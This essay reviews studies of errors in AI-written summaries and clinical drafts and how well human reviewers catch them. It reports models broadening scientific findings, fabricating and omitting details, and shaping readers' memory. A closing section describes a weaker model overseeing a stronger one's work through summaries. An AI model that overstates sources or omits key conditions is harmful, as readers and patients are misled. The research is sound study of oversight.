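In the first round of development, the doctors could answer only yes or no when asked whether they would sign a summary, and they refused 47 percent. Before the second round, the team improved the instructions and the selection of notes, and added the answer "yes, with minor changes". Refusals fell to 18 percent, but the share of summaries that the doctors would sign unchanged rose only from 53 to 54 percent. The summaries may have improved, but the new answer could also explain much of the drop in refusals.

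### Summaries that claim more than the paper does

A summary can mislead even when no single fact in it is wrong, for example by saying that a drug works when the trial found that it helped a certain group of patients for six months. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested how often models broaden findings in this way. They collected 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The summaries came from ten models, the newest from early 2025.

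The researchers counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without saying how many, reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the example of a treatment that "was effective in this study" becoming one that "is effective".

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. Nearly all the recent models produced many more, and for most of those tested, asking for accuracy made things worse:

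| Medical abstracts and their summaries | Broad conclusions, plain request | Broad conclusions, request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 of 100 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Across models, asking for inaccuracies to be avoided multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have prompted it, but they did not test this. They tried only one wording, so the result casts doubt only on that instruction. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals in how often they generalised. Setting the models to produce less random text made broad conclusions less likely.

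Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were about as cautious as the articles. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as nearly five times as likely, but odds are not the same as probabilities. If half of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 83 percent of the models' summaries had one. The experts were also writing for other experts, and university press officers might have been less cautious.

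Some of these changes matter much more than others. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, compared with a placebo. LLaMA's summary left out the dose and duration and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, which could mislead a doctor. DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers where the abstract had "was associated", a change few readers would notice or act on. Both count equally in the totals. Peters and Chin-Yee assessed only whether the broader statements went beyond the source, not whether they were true.

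Two studies from 2026 address related questions but don't repeat the test on newer models. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and two leading models interpret statements such as "the treatment is effective". The models may read these statements more widely than the scientists who write them intend, which could explain part of the broadening. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion section. That study used one model and a few journals from a single publisher. If the pattern is general, a summary can match the abstract and still overstate the research, because the qualifications are in a part of the paper that the model wasn't given.

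### People also err and omit

A common reply to these audits is that people make the same mistakes, so AI summaries should be compared with human ones rather than with perfection. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* makes that comparison. Ten specialists each summarized the research on one clinical question, and three models answered the same questions using abstracts from a medical database. Each specialist then graded the summaries for five other questions without knowing who had written them.

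| Average score out of 10 | Specialists | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

The specialists' own summaries lost points for misreading studies and leaving out important concepts, so the reply is partly right. Sonnet lost the fewest points for fabricated content. But the specialists lost the fewest for missing concepts, and the graders preferred their summary to the three others in 26 of 50 cases. The differences between the specialists and Sonnet were not statistically significant, but with 50 gradings of each, that does not show that the two were equally good, and the gap in usefulness came close to significance. The graders also correctly identified the human summary 64 percent of the time, so they were not fully blinded.

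In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) had clinicians compare 292 pairs of discharge summaries at a Dutch hospital, without knowing which summary was written by a physician and which by GPT-4o. The clinicians rated the two as equally correct, the physicians' as more complete and GPT-4o's as more concise. The total scores were the same because conciseness made up for missing information. But when asked whether they would trust each summary in routine care, both reviewers trusted 95.5 percent of the physicians' summaries and 85.3 percent of GPT-4o's.

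Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians write notes from transcripts. The clinicians' notes had slightly more fabrications than the models' notes but fewer omissions. Asgari and colleagues also say their best set-ups make fewer errors than people do, citing an earlier study that found one error and four omissions in an average human note. That comparison is weaker because different reviewers did the counting in the earlier study, and because Asgari and colleagues refined their instructions on the same consultations they used to measure the improvement. They all worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes clinical notes.

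In all three comparisons, people did better than models at keeping what was in the source. A manager who replaces a human assistant's summary with a model's might therefore see no more false statements but lose more conditions and exceptions.

### What an audit cannot measure

An audit counts the errors in a summary, but not how many of them a reader would notice. Auditors have the source open and know to look for mistakes. Asgari and colleagues' software also highlighted the closest matching sentences in the other document. In the Imperial study, a doctor took about 10 minutes to check one summary. Someone who reads a summary to save time doesn't check it this way. An omission can be serious if it is the main event, as in video summaries that left out a collision, or if an official reads a summary of an asylum interview before deciding a case.

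Reports from ordinary users can undercount errors. Physicians who tried an AI tool for discharge summaries at Stanford reported some omissions and inaccuracies but few fabrications, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. The tool may have been better than the ones in the audits, or the physicians may have noticed less than an auditor would. Audits also miss any error that both reviewers overlook.

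Audits also measure accuracy against the source, which can itself be incomplete. In three of the nine test cases at Imperial, the doctors had to ask the team that had treated the patient for information missing from the notes. Goldsmith and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 39 percent of the information in discharge summaries came from outside the electronic record.

None of these audits measures whether an error in the manager's report would still be visible in a summary of it. Two experiments come close. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with altered summaries, however, the models never saw the original documents. Asgari and colleagues tested revision rather than summarising, by giving a model a clinical note with fabrications and omissions to see how well a second pass could repair it.

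A researcher could test summaries directly by planting errors in a report, having a model summarise it, and recording whether the summary repeats each error, drops it, corrects it without comment or warns the reader about it. The share of errors repeated or warned about is v, which the manager assumed to be 0.3 in the calculation.

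## Experiments in which people check AI drafts by hand

The manager assumed that a reader notices 60 percent of visible errors. No audit measures this share, r, but researchers can measure it by giving people AI drafts with known errors, asking them to correct the drafts, and counting the errors that remain.

Researchers can plant errors in a draft or use ones the model made. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the model's own, but if researchers use the model's own errors, someone first has to find them all. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, had two people mark the errors in the same 33 notes. Together they marked 329 errors, only 171 of which were on both lists. Most of the others were trivial, but an auditor working alone would have missed many errors.

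### Twenty physicians and four flawed replies

Biro and colleagues (2025, npj Digital Medicine) recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. In a simulation, each physician edited and sent AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts were flawed, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

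In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed about two thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and each one got past at least 13 of them. Only one physician corrected all four flawed drafts, and that physician may have been lucky rather than unusually careful. If everyone had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, a group of 20 would include someone who caught all four about one time in five.

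Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, at least 20 percent must have edited the draft but left the error in.

Physicians missed the misspelled name and the ketoacidosis at broadly similar rates, although the name was visible on the page and catching the ketoacidosis meant noticing what the reply left out. Five of the 20 physicians caught the ketoacidosis. This fits the experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, but a sample of 20 is too small to reveal a moderate difference.

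Afterwards, 95 percent of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90 percent said they trusted them and 75 percent thought they were safe to use. The physicians were rating the drafts as a whole, and 14 of the 18 had no planted error, so these answers are less careless than they may seem. But the physicians could account only for the errors they had noticed, and clinicians' own reports of errors in daily use have the same weakness.

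Biro and colleagues suspect that the many sound drafts made the physicians less watchful. If so, reviewers might catch an even smaller share of the flawed drafts in a clinic where one in a hundred is flawed instead of four in 18. But the physicians may have taken less care than usual because no patient could be harmed in the simulation. All of them worked from drafts, so the study can't show how often they would have made the same mistakes on their own, such as taking the ketoacidosis for a stomach bug.

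### Errors that doctors remove and errors they leave

The same doctors can catch one kind of error well and another poorly. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a medRxiv preprint posted in October 2026, describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to two groups. Doctors assembled the first group's discharge documents from standard templates. For the second group, they corrected drafts by an open-weight model that ran on the hospital's own computers. The final analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI-assisted documents.

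The doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but fixed only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. With so few errors of each kind, the true catch rate could be about 61 to 93 percent for the unsupported statements and 13 to 48 percent for the abbreviations, but the two ranges do not overlap.

A likely reason is that a doctor who has just treated a child remembers the visit, and an invented statement conflicts with that memory. A wrongly expanded abbreviation, however, appears where the doctor expects a medical term. For example, "RA" can mean room air, right atrium or rheumatoid arthritis, and a doctor who skims the sentence may read the meaning she had in mind instead of the one written.

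None of the 117 final records for physicians contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential, so the 16 wrong expansions that survived were less serious than one might expect from their number. However, by the rule of three, the result is still compatible with a serious discrepancy in up to about 5 percent of AI-assisted records. Families understood the discharge information about equally well in both groups.

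Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, tested a model they had built for a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order. An audit of the 50 drafts found one fabrication, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced one left it in. One error is too few to estimate how often physicians catch fabrications, or to show that experience made the difference. The physicians had also written their own note on the same patient shortly before, so they knew the case better than most reviewers would.

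The audit also found six omissions. Song and colleagues looked for the missing items in the notes that the physicians had written by hand, and 21 of those 36 notes lacked them too. They conclude that the items were probably unimportant. But doctors may overlook the same things as the model, in which case their review protects less against omissions than it seems to. Song and colleagues did not check how often the physicians restored the missing items when editing the drafts, which would have helped to settle the question.

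### Why counting edits does not measure safety

A hospital can easily count how many drafts or words its doctors change. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that researchers commonly use such measures for AI-drafted replies to patients, and that clinicians edited nearly all the drafts before sending them. Frequent edits do not necessarily show careful review, since the doctors in the paediatric trial edited 48 of 58 drafts and still left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions in place.

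Many edits have nothing to do with errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians who corrected names and doses but also turned paragraphs into bullet lists, moved a patient's surgical history to another section and cut repetition. Suppose a draft gives the wrong dose of a drug. One doctor rewrites three paragraphs for style but leaves the wrong dose in place, while another corrects the dose by changing one digit. A count of changed words would make the first doctor look more thorough. A draft may also go unedited because it is correct.

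Measuring safety requires listing the errors in the original draft and checking which remain in the final text. Yesil recommends that hospitals do this routinely. It takes more work than counting edits because someone has to check the draft against the source.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much editing drafts would need by comparing them with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. They trained a model to match the content of each draft to the clinician's reply, then calculated the share of the draft that the clinician could keep (precision) and the share of the clinician's reply that the draft contained (recall). On 300 real messages, drafts from three small models given only basic instructions averaged 7 percent precision and 26 percent recall, so an editor would have to delete 93 percent of the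 average draft and write 74 percent of the clinician's reply.

Few clinicians would go that far, because a draft can differ from what they would have written and still be good. The estimate therefore measures disagreement with one clinician's reply rather than errors. But comparing the draft with a complete reply can reveal omissions that a sentence-by-sentence check would miss. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux who wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft said the medicine might require changes to her diet. Her physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant, which a reviewer who only checked whether the draft's advice was true might not have thought to ask.

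### Evidence that review removes errors

Human review can remove most of the errors in a text. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which human review reduced the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. The study covered 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016 and speech-recognition software transcribed, so it predates the use of language models for this work.

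Most of the improvement came from professional transcriptionists, who corrected the notes before the physicians saw them. They reduced the share of notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6 to 14.7 percent, and the physicians who reviewed and signed the notes reduced it to 7.8 percent. The transcriptionists removed about 91 percent of the individual errors, reducing the number from 468 to 41, and the physicians removed about half of the rest, leaving 21.

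The errors left for the physicians were probably the harder ones, as in Han's model, so this does not prove that transcriptionists are better reviewers. But transcriptionists correct such text for a living and can usually replay the recording. Half of the physicians signed a note more than 23 hours after it came back, when their memory of the dictation had probably faded.

Speech recognition also makes some errors that are easy to see, such as "cereal" for "serial", and others that leave a sentence reading normally. In one note, the doctor dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

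| Study | Reviewers | Errors in the text they received | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, from PcMED Project | 20 physicians | 4 flawed drafts each | About 33% |
| Paediatric trial, from Yesil | Emergency doctors | 22 unsupported additions | 82% |
| Paediatric trial, from Yesil | Emergency doctors | 22 wrong expansions | 27% |
| Song and colleagues | 6 emergency physicians | 1 fabrication each | 83% |
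| Zhou and colleagues | Transcriptionists | 468 clinically significant errors | 91% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Physicians, after transcriptionists | 41 clinically significant errors | 49% |

The manager's assumed 60 percent is well within this range, but the range is too wide to help her much in choosing a number. None of the reviewers had a second model, and almost all of them either knew the patients or dictation behind the text or had the patient's message in front of them. A manager reading a report on an unfamiliar supplier has less to compare it with.

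A reviewer can also prevent harm by rejecting a text she can't repair. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents carry out social science studies, from choosing a question to writing the paper. In part of the experiment, they varied whether a researcher had to approve the question, the method and publication. They also varied whether fixed code or code written by the model processed the data. Three experts then judged whether each study had a critical flaw.

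| Share of studies that failed | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Failures were less common with human approval in both rows, but each percentage comes from only 20 studies, so chance could explain either difference. Zhu and colleagues also counted a refusal to publish a flawed study as a success, so the figures combine studies that people improved with studies that people stopped. If the manager sent back the supplier report, she would avoid a bad contract but still need a supplier.

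### What changes the catch rate

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether being told that work came from an AI makes reviewers more suspicious or more trusting. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, each marked as correct or incorrect, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the pupil deserved an 8. In the lenient version, one was correct and the pupil deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI had.

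When the score was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.38 points with the colleague label and 1.58 with the AI label. Adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds raised the difference to 0.30 points, or 22 percent of the error with the colleague label. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. That estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size, but an analysis of harsh and lenient scores together found that the label mattered more for harsh ones.

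The suggested score seems to have mattered more than the label. Even when the harsh suggestion of 5 came from a colleague, the teachers' grades were off by 1.38 points on average, almost half the 3-point error they would have made by leaving it unchanged. The teachers could work out the right grade by counting the correct answers, which is much easier than checking a discharge summary, yet some still got it wrong. None of the four groups graded this exercise without a suggestion, so some of the error may reflect the teachers' own grading habits.

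Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the label's effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. This explanation is less well supported than the effect, because the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and the teachers on average rated the AI as less able than a colleague.

The appearance of a text can also affect reviewers. In an experiment by Atlassian, a teamwork software company, 903 office workers reviewed a proposal to reduce IT support requests. The proposal had two deliberate flaws. It described a self-help website but no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of the number of support requests. Some participants read a rough version and others one that AI had polished.

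People who reviewed the polished version were 22 percent less likely to notice the missing plan and 15 percent less likely to notice the wrong measure, even though they spent 62 percent more time on their review. Reviewers who spend more time therefore do not always catch more flaws, because the text itself can take longer to read.

A third group received the polished version with an "Early Draft" label and a request for feedback, which removed almost all of the effect on reviewing. Atlassian credits the label, but the request could have had the same effect. The company also reports the drops in detection only as relative changes, so a 22 percent drop could mean a fall from 80 to 62 percent of reviewers or from 20 to 16 percent. A model, rather than a person, sorted the written answers.

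Experience may protect reviewers somewhat. In Atlassian's experiment, polish made little difference to managers or to workers over 45, and the AI label had a clear effect on Greek teachers under 51 but not on older ones. The evidence for an age difference among the teachers is weak, however, because the two groups' uncertainty ranges overlap. Biro and colleagues' participants, all practising physicians, still missed most of the errors.

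### When the draft is better than the reviewer

As models improve, reviewers may more often receive drafts better than anything they would have written, and their changes could make those drafts worse. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) compares the work of models alone with the work of people who used them. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, such as evaluating vendor contracts, either without AI or with one of 13 models. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7.

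On tasks that involved only analysis and writing, people without AI received an average grade of 3.52, compared with 4.34 for people with AI. When the models worked alone, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them raised the grade by about half a point, and the best models scored above 6. But people who used AI scored about 4.3 regardless of which model they used, which was higher than the weakest models scored alone and well below the strongest. Merali concludes that participants improved weak output and made strong output worse.

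The experiment is weak evidence about review, because participants had to produce the work with a chatbot rather than check a finished draft. Some may never have obtained the answer that earned the model a 6, perhaps because they described the task incompletely, asked for help with only one part or stopped once the result seemed good enough. Any of these would lower the grade before review began. A direct test would give participants the model's finished answer and grade it before and after they edited it.

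Song and colleagues came close to doing that. Three physicians who did not know how each note had been written scored the AI drafts, the edited drafts and the notes written by hand from 1 to 5:

| Average score | AI draft | Edited draft | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.34 | 4.23 | 4.03 |
| Correctness | 4.45 | 4.38 | 4.20 |
| Conciseness | 3.98 | 4.23 | 4.11 |
| Clinical usefulness | 4.16 | 4.17 | 3.85 |

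Editing made the notes more concise but slightly less complete and correct. The losses may not be real, because the graders saw each AI draft six times, once for each physician, and could have come to recognise it. When the researchers counted only the first viewing, the draft and the edited version no longer differed significantly in completeness or correctness. Still, the physicians' edits did not make the notes more accurate on average, even though five of the six physicians deleted the fabrication.

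### The time that editing takes

In Song and colleagues' experiment, physicians took a median of 69.5 seconds per note when writing by hand and 32 seconds when they had an AI draft to review. They always wrote by hand first, so part of the saving may come from having seen the cases before.

The experiment also gives a rough break-even like the manager's. A typical saving of 35 seconds per note adds up to about 2.9 hours over 300 notes, and one fabrication survived in those notes. If the notes written by hand contained no fabrications, the drafts would be worthwhile as long as putting that one right took less than 2.9 hours. The drafts may compare better than this, because the graders found the notes written by hand less correct overall.

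O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, and that few studies measure editing time. For replies to patients, the scoping review found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. The drafts were generally longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves, so clinicians had more to read and cut.

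Dartmouth warns that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply from scratch. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how much text clinicians would change, but not how long this would take. Training the models on clinicians' replies and preferences reduced the estimated editing by 26 percent. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the study, reports that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on short messages. He guesses that drafts help substantially only when the physician has to change less than 30 percent of the content.

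These times also depend on how carefully people check. The physicians in Seoul spent about half a minute reading and editing a short note, while a doctor in Goldsmith and colleagues' study took about 10 minutes to check a discharge summary against a patient's records. The documents differed, so the two times are not directly comparable. But a hospital that plans its staffing around half a minute per note should not expect reviewers to catch as many errors as they would in a 10-minute check.

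## Experiments on readers who see a summary instead of, before or beside the source

The reviewers who edited AI drafts always had the whole draft in front of them, but a reader of summaries may never open the source, or may have seen it a day earlier and remember only part of it. The manager's calculation covered only whether an error was visible in the summary. A summary can also change what its reader remembers, what she expects to find in the source and whether she opens it.

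### Reading a summary after seeing the event

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, studied errors in AI summaries of a video and how such errors affect people who have watched it. They used two nearly identical 25-second animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. One clip has a stop sign at the junction and the other has a yield sign.

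SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, five times per model and clip. Each of the 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 mistakes. On average they left out 51.6 percent of the central details, and 19 never mentioned that the car hit the pedestrian. Twelve added things that were not in the clip, such as extra vehicles.

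Three hundred words are plenty to describe 25 seconds of video, so lack of space cannot explain why the collision is missing. The models may not have recognised the collision at all, which would make this a different failure from the omissions in medical notes, where the source was text. The 20 summaries describe practically the same video, so 19 out of 20 is not a general error rate for video summaries.

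For the second part, 331 people watched one of the clips and came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it and answer 12 questions, each with two possible answers. The crucial question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Of the 328 people who passed the attention checks, those who had read an accurate summary answered it correctly 83.6 percent of the time, compared with 44.8 percent for those whose summary named the wrong sign. Participants remembered at least some of the clip, since 96.6 percent of answers on whether it took place by day or night were correct.

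Guessing would give 50 percent. If about half the participants read the misleading version, the margin of error on the 44.8 percent is about 8 points, so misled readers did about as well as if they had guessed. Some participants may never have noticed the sign, and others may have remembered it but trusted the text more, so this doesn't prove that the summary erased a memory. The accurate summary reminded its readers of the right answer, so the 38.8-point gap includes both the harm from the misleading summary and the help from the accurate one.

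The two parts of the study also concern different errors. Omissions were the main error in the first part. In the second, the researchers made the misleading summaries by editing AI-written text to name the wrong sign, so they tested only one plausible wrong detail. Someone who saw a car hit a pedestrian would probably notice if the summary left that out, but the experiment did not test this.

The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. Neither this label nor participants' trust in AI or familiarity with it affected how often they accepted the wrong sign, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Beliefs about AI use did influence ratings in *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), in which 69 readers with machine-learning expertise evaluated research abstracts, even though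 the readers could not reliably tell which ones a model had written or edited.

### Correcting a summary from memory

Doctors who sign AI-drafted notes and police officers who sign AI-drafted reports often have to correct them from memory. That works only if they remember the event better than the draft describes it. The doctors in the paediatric trial, who had just seen the child, removed most of the unsupported statements. Sim and colleagues' participants read the summary a day or two after the event, and many of the physicians in Zhou and colleagues' study waited about as long before signing a note.

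If everyone who chose the right sign would also have corrected the summary, readers in this situation would have caught about 45 percent of the errors, compared with the 60 percent the manager assumed for herself. The true share would be lower than 45 percent, because some of the right answers were guesses.

An older experiment suggests that timing makes this worse. SmarterArticles recounts how, in 1978, Loftus, Miller and Burns showed 1,242 people slides of a similar accident and later gave some of them misleading information. This information distorted their memory more when it came just before the memory test than when it came right after the slides. A doctor who opens a draft the next day and signs it at once is therefore in the worse of these two positions.

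However, Sim and colleagues tested memory, not how well people correct a summary, and a reviewer looking for errors may do better. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, tested the effect of an AI-generated police report. In a conference poster, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the same team reports that errors in such a report can distort people's memory and view of the incident, and that actively reviewing the report was one of two safeguards that partly protected people.

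Misleading AI output can give readers false memories of a source even when the delay is shorter than a day. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment with five groups of 36 people. Everyone read an article and did a short unrelated task, and then four of the groups either read a GPT-4o summary of the article or discussed it with the model. The summary or discussion was honest for some groups and misleading for others. Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* reports that people given a misleading version also retained less of the true information and were less confident about what they did recall. A reviewer given a misleading summary might therefore miss the false passages and also start to doubt the correct ones.

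A recording, or a few notes the doctor made during the visit, would stay the same whatever the summary contained. She could also write down the main facts before opening the draft, although none of these experiments tested that.

### Reading a summary instead of the source

The manager who reads only summaries has no memory of the reports to distort, and everything she knows about them comes from the summaries. This can be an advantage if the aim is to learn the main facts. In two experiments, *Generating the Past* (2025) found that readers of AI-written summaries of historical events scored higher on knowledge tests than readers of expert blog posts or Wikipedia articles, even when the summaries were politically biased. A clear summary can therefore also make a slanted account easy to remember.

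Melumad and Yun (2025) reached a less favourable result in *PNAS Nexus* when they compared learning from language models with learning through web search. Among more than 10,000 participants, those who learned from AI summaries ended up with shallower knowledge, according to *The summary that ate the caveat*. The two results are compatible, because a reader can recall the facts in a short text and still know little about how they fit together, where they came from or what else there is to know. For approving a contract, this deeper knowledge matters more than recall, because the manager needs it to suspect that a cancellation clause has an exception.

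Reading only a summary can also change decisions. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports an experiment in which 84 percent of people said they would buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews, compared with 52 percent after reading the reviews. The result doesn't show which group made the better choice. But a manager who reads only summaries of reports might similarly approve more of them, even if she were no better at telling sound reports from flawed ones.

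Many people who see a summary first don't go on to the source. *Design AI-Generated Summaries for Online Video Platforms* describes a field experiment on a video-sharing site, where informative AI summaries reduced views of both science videos and humanities and history videos. Summaries designed to spark curiosity increased engagement with the humanities and history videos but reduced it for the science ones. Skipping a video after reading an informative summary may be a sensible use of time, but a reviewer who plans to read the summary first and the source afterwards may never read the source.

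### Reading a summary before the source

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, participants first saw the seller's description. Half then read Amazon's AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half read them in the opposite order. Participants rated the product on a five-point scale after each step.

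The researchers edited each summary into a favourable and an unfavourable version. For example, customers found the camera easy to use in one version and difficult in the other. The four reviews were also either all favourable or all unfavourable, so the summary and the reviews agreed for some products and conflicted for others.

Wang and colleagues' regression gives the average shift towards the summary for a participant whose earlier rating was average:

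| Shift in attitude towards the summary, in points | Summary read before the reviews | Summary read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Unfavourable summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |

The same summary moved opinions about twice as far when people read it before the reviews as when they read it after them. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, the reviews moved attitudes by about 0.7 points more than the summary did, so people who had formed a first impression from the summary revised it after reading the reviews. Unfavourable summaries may have had a larger effect partly because of the scale, since people who already liked a product after reading the seller's description had little room to rate it higher.

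Participants ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6 percent of cases, but it had the larger influence on their ratings in 27 to 28 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much the summaries affect them. Reading order could also explain part of the gap. If the summary comes first and the reviews agree with it, the summary produces most of the change, but the reader may reasonably find the detailed reviews more helpful.

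The shopping experiment applies only partly to document review. Wang and colleagues measured changes of opinion about products, which had no correct rating, so they could not tell whether either order led to more errors. The conflicts between summary and source were also easy to see, because an edited summary reversed almost every judgement in the original and the source was four short reviews. In the supplier report, the conflict might be one figure on page 23. A manager who has read in the summary that the supplier is cheap could pass over that figure without noticing that anything needs revising.

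The first text a person reads affects her judgement more than she realises, and this finding probably does carry over. Ghanem made a similar point about reviewers who see a machine's verdict before forming their own. The effect could be larger in document review than in the experiment, because four reviews take a minute or two to read, while many people would not get through 40 pages.

### Reading a summary beside the source

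A good summary can also help someone who could not make full use of the source alone. In 2026, researchers tested this as a way to oversee research by AI agents. If agents produced 10,000 pieces of AI safety research, a person might have to decide from a short summary whether a new model was safe to deploy. The experiment used invented languages in place of the research and a weaker model in place of the person.

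Researchers created 48 languages and translated 100 phrases from each into English. A strong model worked out the grammar from these examples and summarised it within a length limit. A weaker model, Gemma-3-12B, then used the summary to translate 40 new phrases. Every model had a glossary, so the summary had to convey only the grammar. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the best summaries, at a limit of 150 tokens, or about 110 words.

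| What Gemma received besides the glossary | New phrases translated correctly |
|---|---|
| All 100 examples | 40% |
| Opus 4.8's best summary | 43% |
| Both | 50% |

The difference between the first two rows is within the margin of error, so Opus's summary of about 110 words helped Gemma about as much as all 100 examples. Adding the summary to the examples helped in 39 of the 48 languages. Opus translated 99 percent of the phrases correctly from the same examples, so its summary gave Gemma only a fraction of that ability.

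The researchers also tested checking, which is closer to what a reviewer does. They paired each correct translation with one that broke a single grammar rule, and asked the weaker model, Gemma, to judge whether a translation was right. With Opus's summaries, Gemma was right up to 77 percent of the time, more often than with the 100 examples or the complete rulebook. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, translated no better with the summary than with the glossary alone, but the summary raised its accuracy at checking from 51 percent, about chance, to 64 percent. A reader may therefore be able to check work she could not have done herself.

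This result applies to the manager only if she changes which documents she has summarised. In the experiment, the summaries described the evidence for the grammar, and the weaker model used them to judge separate translations. The manager would similarly need a summary of the price list and the contract to check the report against, because a summary of the report itself gives her nothing independent to compare it with.

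Gemma translated most accurately with short summaries. With Opus's summaries, its accuracy fell by 6.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 12.5) between the best length and the longest, probably because the extra words made the same rules harder to apply. In the checking task, accuracy rose with summary length up to about 300 tokens, and longer summaries did no harm. A reviewer who asks for the shortest possible summary may therefore check the text less accurately.

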